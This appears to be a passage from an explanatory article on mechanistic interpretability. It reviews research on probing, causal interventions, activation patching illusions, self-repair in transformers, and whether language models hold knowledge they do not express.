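| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read where phrases start and end, but deleting this information slightly raised BERT's word accuracy. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered it, especially for small grammatical words. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing the 12 part-of-speech types cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 percent to 4, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT then guessed "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

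This experiment gives little support for Elazar and colleagues' further conclusion that grammatical roles are important for word prediction. To delete the roles, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When the words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either kind of removal. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much the property matters, but with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong correlation. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that BERT can hold information without using it.

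### Why a removal must be complete and selective

An incomplete removal leaves a usable copy of the information behind. As with the OR gate, the verb then doesn't change, so the subject's number looks unused.

A removal can also delete too much. If subjects and nearest nouns usually agree in number in the probe's training sentences, a probe for the nearest noun's number may rely partly on the subject's. Removing the probe's direction then also damages the network's information about the subject. The network gets the verb wrong, which makes the nearest noun look important when it isn't.

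*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems with separate "validation" probes trained on different sentences. Completeness measures how fully an intervention removes a property such as grammatical number. It is 1 if the validation probe then gives singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each, 0.2 if it gives one of them 0.9, and 0 if it gives one of them 1. Selectivity, also scored from 0 to 1, measures how little the readings for other properties change.

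They tested several methods on BERT, which had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like the one about the boy. The removal method from amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same probes, but instead of deleting the subject's number, it pushes the activations to the opposite side, so that singular becomes plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. BERT had been right 98.6 percent of the time, and after this change it got nearly every verb wrong, which is strong evidence that the subject's number is active in BERT's last layer.

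Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because deleting the number puts the model in a state that no sentence would produce. "Boy" can become "boys", but every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural. The unusual state also makes the completeness score less reliable, because the validation probes were trained only on ordinary activations and may have misclassified the altered ones. The true completeness could therefore be higher than 0.33.

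No single method was best at every layer of BERT. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduced a newer method, HDMI, and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a much smaller model. HDMI achieved perfect completeness, and it balanced completeness and selectivity better than AlterRep on most of the grammatical tests.

This weakens the result about phrase boundaries somewhat, because BERT might have used traces of them that a linear probe couldn't detect. Information can survive this kind of removal. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

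### Does changing the probe's reading change the answer?

Researchers can also steer along a probe's direction. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, looked for a model's estimate of whether it can solve a problem, formed before it writes anything. They kept 423 maths problems that a model had solved and 423 that it had failed, matched by topic and length so that a probe couldn't predict success from either alone. Probes at the last token of the problem predicted success with 70 to 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

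Sanyal and colleagues then took problems that the probe expected the model to fail, and added the probe's direction to the activations:

| Problems | Probe's probability of success, before and after | Problems solved (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4 → 8.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6 → 12.8 |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9 → 10.8 |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1 → 13.1 |

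They conclude that the model's belief about its own ability is a "passive observer", but their results don't establish this. Adding α times *w* to the activations always raises the probe's score by α(*w*·*w*), whether or not anything else in the model responds. The big change in the probe's reading was therefore guaranteed, and there is no independent evidence that the model's own estimate changed.

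Even if the model's confidence did change, the percentage of problems solved is a poor measure of the effect, because confidence doesn't by itself make the model better at solving problems. It should affect whether the model gives up, how long it works and how sure it says it is, but the main experiments measured only correct answers. The probe may also have detected the difficulty of the problem rather than any opinion the model had about it, since the probe's labels recorded only whether the model succeeded.

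Sanyal and colleagues give a geometric explanation for their result. By one measure, the activations spread over 34 to 44 dimensions before the model starts writing, but over only 16 to 18 during its reasoning. But a drop in dimensions doesn't stop earlier activations from having effects. For example, the answer to a yes-or-no question has a single dimension, yet it can depend on anything in the question.

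A better test is to change a representation and then ask the model a question whose answer should depend on it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found directions for categories such as "part of France" in four language models. To test decoding, they took the activation for "Paris" and checked which category's direction matched it best. To test the causal effect, they subtracted the "part of France" direction, added the "part of Germany" direction, and checked whether the model then rated "Germany" more likely than "France" to complete "Paris is part of".

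The two results came apart most clearly in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models. This table compares it with the smallest:

| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: steered | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Qwen3 14B: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
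| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In the control tests, shuffling the category labels reduced decoding accuracy to below 0.02 in every model. Random directions of the same size almost never steered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B.

Despite its low score, Qwen3 14B was presumably using some representation of the facts about organisms, because Sakata and colleagues tested only facts that the models had got right in a multiple-choice quiz. The low score shows that the directions that worked well for reading the category gave little control over the answer. The model may use other directions, or have other routes to the answer that compensate for the change. Directions learned from one subject also tended to work for decoding another but rarely for steering it, so a probe's success on new subjects is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

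When steering worked, it sometimes also changed the model's related answers to match. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also led the model to rate Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, although nobody had edited the region or the continent.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

If a probe can read the right answer while the model gives a wrong one, the model seems to be failing to use information it has. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call such errors procedural hallucinations. They wrote prompts that set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked the model for KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word 12 times.

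When each word was followed by 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 20 percent of 800 trials. In 64 percent of its errors, it named a wrong word from a list of about 50 candidates. On these wrong-word trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for picking a candidate at random.

The 73.9 percent is the best of four conditions. Doubling the filler reduced accuracy to 39.0 percent, and accuracy was 35.4 and 12.4 percent in the two conditions of a different task, where the prompt changed one key's value twice and asked for its first value. The two percent baseline is also easy to beat. A probe that could tell only which two words the prompt had used, and guessed between them, would be right half the time, which is well below 73.9 percent but above the 39.0 percent with more filler.

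Sion (2026) ran into a related problem in *Before the Choice* when looking for traces of a path that a model had decided not to take. There were so few paths that a probe could identify the chosen one and infer the other by elimination. In a redesigned test, the probe was right 52.1 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Sion didn't conclude that the information was missing, because another probe might have found it.

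Karim and colleagues count information as used only to the extent that the model's final choice reveals it, so by their definition the right answer is mostly unused in their experiment. But suppose the activations raise "apple" from tenth place to second, and "banana" still wins. Removing the information about "apple" would lower the score for "apple", so by the definition of "active" used here, that information would be active but outweighed.

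Their patching results are consistent with this. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, they copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs with misleading filler. Patching one late attention layer moved the score 18 percent of the way back towards the right word, while patching the final MLP moved it 20 percent in the wrong direction. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The repetition is a practical fix, but it doesn't show whether the original information was dormant or just too weak.

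### Splitting a truth probe into parts

A probe's direction may mix things that the model uses with things that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. (Whether such directions track what a model believes is a further question.) They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. The probe's score is then roughly a sum over features:

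score ≈ sum of (how strongly the feature is present) × (how closely it lines up with the probe)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe, then ranked them again by how much a tiny change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only about 12 percent of the top features in one ranking were also at the top of the other.

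Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller. Removing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

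Shared features should do better, since they were chosen partly because the output seemed sensitive to them. But sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because the features with the highest sensitivity alone flipped only about 5 percent of answers.

A larger part of the gap seems to come from ignoring how strongly each feature is present. A feature can line up perfectly with the probe and still contribute nothing because it is absent from the current input. When Tiwari and colleagues also took the features' strength into account, the best 16 flipped 17.6 percent of answers, close to the 18.1 percent flipped by removing the probe's entire direction. So the direction as a whole was active, even though many of the features closest to it had little effect.

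The removals didn't make the model more honest, either. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True". The proportion of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent.

### Why do networks keep information they don't use?

Anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so some of the unused information in a network is probably left over from earlier steps. This could explain the phrase boundaries in BERT. When the words were hidden, deleting the boundaries did the most harm around layers 5 to 7, which suggests that BERT uses them there and makes little use of them later.

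Other information may be useful later. Whether "keys" is singular or plural is irrelevant to "locks", but the model would need that information if the text continued "because they are valuable". A language model has no way to determine in advance what a text or a user will require of it. Sion cites research showing that activations contain information about words beyond the next one, and even about correct continuations that the model doesn't write.

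Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, found a lot of surplus information in models that process images. They showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Probes on the residual stream could read the sphere's size and material almost perfectly, along with the number and colours of the other objects. Some of this information was also present in the models' final scores for words they didn't output. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output affects later tokens only through the word the model produces, so these traces can't be there for later use and are more likely to be leftovers.

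Finally, a probe may succeed because the property it looks for correlates with something the model does use. If a model answers questions about the Eiffel Tower using a representation of France, a probe for "Paris" may work quite well even if the model doesn't use "Paris". Word identity causes the same problem more broadly. A model has to represent which words are in its input, so a probe can learn any property that depends only on the word, including Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

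### Unused for what?

An intervention that has no effect on one task may still affect another. Deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm when the words were visible. This supports only the claim that BERT doesn't need linearly readable phrase boundaries in its last layer to identify words it can already see. When the words were hidden, deleting the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. That effect is small, but it makes "BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries" too strong a conclusion.

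The same applies to the other studies. The model's estimate of its own ability might affect how often it says "I don't know", and a follow-up question about the blue sphere's material would presumably make the network use that information. No finite set of tests can rule out every such use, but researchers can at least include a task where the information should matter, as in the control for the recalled city. To test whether the network uses the grammatical number of "keys", they could have it choose between "they are valuable" and "it is valuable".

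## When do patching and ablation give the wrong answer?

Patching and ablation can go wrong in opposite ways. A patch can activate a pathway that the network wasn't using, making a dormant pathway look active. An ablation can remove the representation that was producing the answer and hardly change the output, because other parts of the network compensate. The active representation then looks dormant. Researchers have developed checks for both errors, but these checks miss some cases.

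### A silent pathway that looks active

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the first error arises in a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number *x* and returns the same number:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The third unit does all the work. The first also holds *x*, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is unused. The second has a large outgoing weight but is always zero, so it is silent. (Makelov and colleagues call the first unit "disconnected" and the second "dormant".)

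Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mix of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two, works as well as patching *h*₃. The network's state has the value 5/√2 along this direction when the input is 5, and 1/√2 when the input is 1. Patching the first value into the run on input 1 therefore adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). This works because the unused unit varies with the input and the silent unit can affect the output. A researcher who found only this direction would wrongly conclude that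 it carries the number through the network in an ordinary run.

This example shows a gap in the definition of "active", which requires altering a representation within its normal range. The patched value along the direction is normal, since the network has that value whenever the input is 5. But the patch also sets *h*₂ to 2, which no input does. The definition must therefore require that the states a patch produces are normal, as well as the patched value.

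### The same error in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. To complete a sentence like the one about Mary and John, the model has to name the person whose name appears only once, so it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task.

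The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream. For each direction, they patched in the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should push the model towards the wrong name. A 100 percent cut in the logit difference would give the two names equal logits.

| What the researchers patched | Cut in the logit difference (%) | Answers that switched to the wrong name (%) |
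|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it cut that preference by nearly half. Most of the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which by itself doesn't affect later layers. At least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions are disconnected, because its 3,072 neurons feed into a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so a search for an effective direction can easily include some of them. The researchers even found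 a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The same comparisons can help check whether a direction is misleading. If it is, its effect should shrink when the researcher removes the disconnected part or patches the whole component. Ordinary sentences of the two kinds should also differ mainly along the disconnected part and hardly at all along the rest, as they did in this MLP. For the direction in the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the three heads that copy the name don't read. That direction passed these checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

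They found the same problem with facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, they learned a direction in an MLP that changed where the model placed a landmark, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This helps explain an earlier finding that a popular editing method can overwrite a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Successfully overwriting a fact in some weights therefore doesn't show that they held it, although deleting it from them can.

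### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions and regard them as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units.

Wu and colleagues argue that the main check also rejects *h*₃, the unit that really carries the number. The *h*₃ direction has a disconnected part too, because raising *h*₃ by 2 while lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part and patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

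That figure depends on whether one rescales what remains of the direction, which is shorter than the original. Wu and colleagues patch along it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the remaining direction gives 5, so *h*₃ passes the check. The misleading direction also passes, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same line. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, a better result than the real direction gives. The check can't separate the two directions in this small network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

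Wu and colleagues also point out that one can describe the three-unit network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. If we take the sum and the difference of *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the basic units, the sum carries *x* to the output, the difference cancels it, and *h*₃ carries *x* again. On this description, the misleading direction is a real pathway, and patching it breaks the cancellation. The four-weight memory had a similar ambiguity.

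Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but find it implausible for GPT-2. Their analysis predicts a misleading direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those MLPs contained pairs of pathways that cancelled out, and even more surprising if an MLP with random weights did. Even if some do, the two pathways together contribute nothing to the answer in an ordinary run, so reporting that one of them produced it would be misleading.

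Finally, Wu and colleagues say that finding a direction that switches only 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own studies routinely achieve much higher scores, in one case around 85 percent. They note that a large percentage cut in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent. This criticism of the measure is fair, but it doesn't apply to this result, because GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a cut of 46.7 percent would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1.

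### Harmless and pernicious departures

Patching *h*₃ alone also puts the three-unit network into a state that no input produces, because *h*₁ and *h*₃ are always equal in ordinary runs. This is harmless because no later part of the network uses *h*₁. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes such harmless divergences from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not.

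Some departure from a network's natural states is almost unavoidable. Suppose those states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though both original points are natural. The paper proves that this can happen with any shape except a box lined up with the coordinates. Some experiments go much further and multiply an activation by as much as 15.

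A pernicious departure can happen even without a large multiplier. In one of the paper's examples, a small network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, each with two kinds of input. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B. Both kinds switch to class A, as expected, but one switches because of a hidden unit that class A ordinarily uses, and the other switches only because of a unit that is zero for every natural input. The outputs alone don't show which unit caused the switch. The paper also shows how a patch that looks safe in one context can push the network to a third class in another.

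Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Which pathway produces the effect may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model, but it matters if the claim is that the model was already using the representation.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways of detecting pernicious departures. They planted silent pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways had no effect on any test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them.

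In one task, the model continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of the successes of distributed alignment search came mostly through the planted pathways, which were easier for the search to use than the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions that actually carried gender from the search, it still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples, again mostly through planted pathways.

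A patched state's distance from the model's natural states did not work as a warning sign that the patch had succeeded through a planted pathway. On the gender task, two standard distance measures ranked a success through a planted pathway as further from natural states than a genuine one only 21 to 46 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Genuine successes often needed bigger changes, while a small, ordinary-looking change could set off a planted pathway.

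A better test measures what happens after the patch. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, kept the neurons within those ranges during the patched run, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This ranked the two types of success correctly 82 to 100 percent of the time when the planted pathway pushed some neuron out of its range. It did much worse, at 39 to 70 percent in the three larger models, when Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 neurons that each stayed within their range. Also checking for unusual combinations of neurons helped in some models.

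In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring about patching whole activations, but only for pathways that push single neurons out of range, because the test caught at most 2.6 percent of successes through spread-out pathways. When Liu and Chen barred searches from the main directions, the results were more suspicious in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the test flagged about 30 percent of the searches' successes at choosing the right verb form.

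### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect (140.7 percent) than the whole state that contains it (123.6 percent). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains this by proving that if you split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state shifts the output in the opposite direction.

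For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, the output is their sum, and a new input changes the state by (1, 0). Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis raises it by 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.21. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole state because patching along it also raises the second coordinate, which the new input doesn't change. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state has no effect on the output, but patching along the diagonal still raises it by 0.5. This is a two-dimensional example of the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues describe.

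Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible, which rewards this kind of excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching learned directions with patching whole states at 18,221 places in six small language models, where each place is one region of a sentence at one layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 places. Some places might matter only in combination with others, like one input of an AND gate, so they also patched each place together with another region of the sentence. This barely changed the count. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small, and the median was 4 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input.

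When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, so it had come largely from the training objective. Much of the excess also depended on changes in attention. Holding the attention patterns at their unpatched values removed 58 percent of the excess, but only 10 percent of the effect of patching whole states.

This is compatible with Liu and Chen's finding that unmodified models rarely depend on out-of-range activity, because the two studies measured different things. A direction can have a somewhat larger effect than the whole state without pushing any MLP neuron out of its range, and Liu and Chen counted only cases where out-of-range activity contributed more than the model's typical preference for one answer over the other.

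Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside every learned effect, which takes only a few extra runs. If the whole state has no effect, an effect from part of it isn't evidence that the network uses that place. If the part has a larger effect than the whole, the surplus isn't extra evidence. This comparison would have revealed the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2, but not the one in the three-unit network, where the mix and the whole state both give 5. A larger effect than the whole state's also doesn't prove that a direction is misleading, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has one but passed the other checks.

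### Removing something that is in use

The opposite error arises when a researcher removes a component and others compensate. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads, which they called backup heads, began copying it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind as it recalled facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer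 should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. Several later MLPs, which normally lowered the preferred word's score, also lowered it by less. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The effect appeared even though this model was not trained with parts randomly switched off, a method that might encourage backups.

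Suppose component A contributes 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and component B contributes 0.2. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 2.1. The logit difference loses 3 from A and gains 1.9 from B, so it falls by only 1.1. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would estimate A's contribution at about a third of its real value.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between these two changes:

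self-repair = change in the output − change in the component's direct effect

Self-repair here is −1.1 − (−3) = 1.9. Rushing and Nanda measured it for single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text rather than a special task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one word and larger than the head's original contribution on another, so that removing the head *improved* the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of every loss, say 70 percent, is repaired.

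Some self-repair comes from rescaling and involves no backup. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right word has a score of 20, and a researcher removes a head that contributes 0.5. If the divisor shrinks enough to raise everything by 2 percent, the new score is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89. The score falls by only 0.11, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects.

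An ablation can have less effect than expected for at least three reasons. Another component may take over the ablated component's role, a component that was suppressing the answer may suppress it less, or the model may rescale the remaining activations. Only the first case reveals a backup component, and that component was dormant only if it contributed almost nothing before the ablation.

### A backup or a second cause?

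Philosophers of causation have long studied cases like these. In a case of pre-emption, one assassin shoots and kills a king while a second waits, ready to fire if the first misses. The king would have died even without the first shot. In a case of overdetermination, both assassins fire at once and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. Clark's counterfactual test fails in both cases because it implies that the first assassin didn't cause the death.

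Alice's two reasons for going to the office could fit either pattern, and Stich's version of the Clouseau story is pre-emption.

Theories of actual causation try to identify what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an approach that changes the suspected cause while holding other factors at their actual values. Suppose one assassin shoots and kills a king, while a backup assassin does nothing. If we hold the backup's inaction fixed and remove the first shot, the king lives, so the first shot was a cause. If both assassins fire, removing one shot while holding the other fixed still leaves the king dead. In the version Halpern published in 2015, neither shot is then a cause by itself, but the two together are.

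Researchers usually can't run this test on people, but they can run it fairly easily on a network because they can record and set every internal value. McGrath and colleagues note that a network's computation already has the form of the causal models that such theories use.

Suppose the rest of the network favours the wrong answer by 1 point, so the model needs A or B to get the answer right. This table compares the earlier example with a network in which A and B contribute equally, and with one in which neither does anything:

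| | A is in use, B is a backup | A and B are both in use | Neither is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's contribution in the untouched run | 3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| B's contribution in the untouched run | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Contribution of everything else | −1 | −1 | 2.2 |
| Logit difference in the untouched run | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Without A | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Without B | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Without A or B | −1 | −1 | 2.2 |
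| Without A, with B held at its original value | −0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

A positive number means that the model gives the right answer. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the answer in any of the three networks. Removing both changes it in the first two but not in the third, so joint ablation shows whether A and B matter at all. It doesn't show whether B was a backup or a second cause, because the result is −1 either way. The contributions in the untouched run do show this. In the first network, A supplied 3 points and B almost nothing, while in the second they supplied 1.6 each.

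The last row applies Halpern and Pearl's idea. With B held at 0.2, removing A makes the answer wrong, so A was an actual cause of the right answer. In the second network, with B held at 1.6, the answer stays right when A is removed, as in the example of the two bullets. Both components still count as active there because removing either one reduces the logit difference, even though either one alone is enough to produce the same printed word.

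"Silent" is a matter of degree, too. In the first network, B was slightly active at 0.2 and had another 1.9 in reserve.

A component's contribution in the untouched run is easy to measure only when the component adds directly to the output. If component A works mainly by feeding later components, its direct contribution may be close to zero even though the answer depends on it. The researcher then has to remove A, hold the suspected backups, such as B, at their original values, and let the other components respond. This combination of values might never occur naturally. It is acceptable if the claim is about what produced the answer in the original run, where B did have that value, but the researcher has to check that the combination doesn't activate another dormant pathway.

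Joint ablation also depends on finding every backup. If a third component can take over when A and B are both missing, the model still gives the same answer and A looks unused. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the attention heads of GPT-2 small alone make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. A more efficient method, used by McGrath and colleagues, is to record how much each later component's contribution changes after the first ablation. Those whose contributions grow are the likely backups.

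### A checklist

Before claiming that a representation is **active** on some input, a researcher should:

1. State the input, the measure of the output and the replacement value, and take that value from a closely matched prompt.
2. Patch the whole state at the same place, and give a learned direction no credit for any effect beyond that of the whole.
3. Remove the disconnected part of a learned direction, rescale what is left and patch again.
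4. Keep later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and see how much of the effect survives. Then do the same with the attention patterns held at their unpatched values.
5. Repeat the experiment on new prompts and with random directions.

Before claiming that a representation is **dormant**, a researcher should:

1. Show that the network holds the information, and that the same intervention changes the answer on a prompt where the information ought to matter.
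2. Measure the logit difference as well as the printed word.
3. Measure what the representation contributes in the untouched run, including through later components.
4. Remove it and record which later components change. Then remove those components along with it, and in a separate run hold them at their original values.
5. Say whether the representation is unevoked, unused or silent, and on which inputs.

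## Can a model keep knowledge that it does not express?

A language model can store the answer to a question and still get the question wrong, sometimes a thousand times in a row. This is hard to demonstrate because probes read activations, and can't detect a fact that is stored in the weights but doesn't show up in the activations. Researchers have to get the model to express the fact by showing it the answer, giving it a hint, changing a few of its weights or retraining it. Any of these methods could also give the model the information they are looking for.

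### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. Take all the correct answers to a question, however worded, and all the plausible wrong ones. Score each answer, then compare every correct answer with every wrong one:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A model that knows the answer perfectly has a *K* of 1. The value of *K* depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as how likely it is to generate the answer or to reply "correct" when asked to check it. An internal score can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher *K* than any external score.

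Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, which asked who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, used another model to grade them, and added the true answer if it wasn't among them. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the tested model's activations as it processed the question followed by a candidate answer.

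One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Right or wrong | Probability of generating it | Probability of "correct" when asked to check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
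| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

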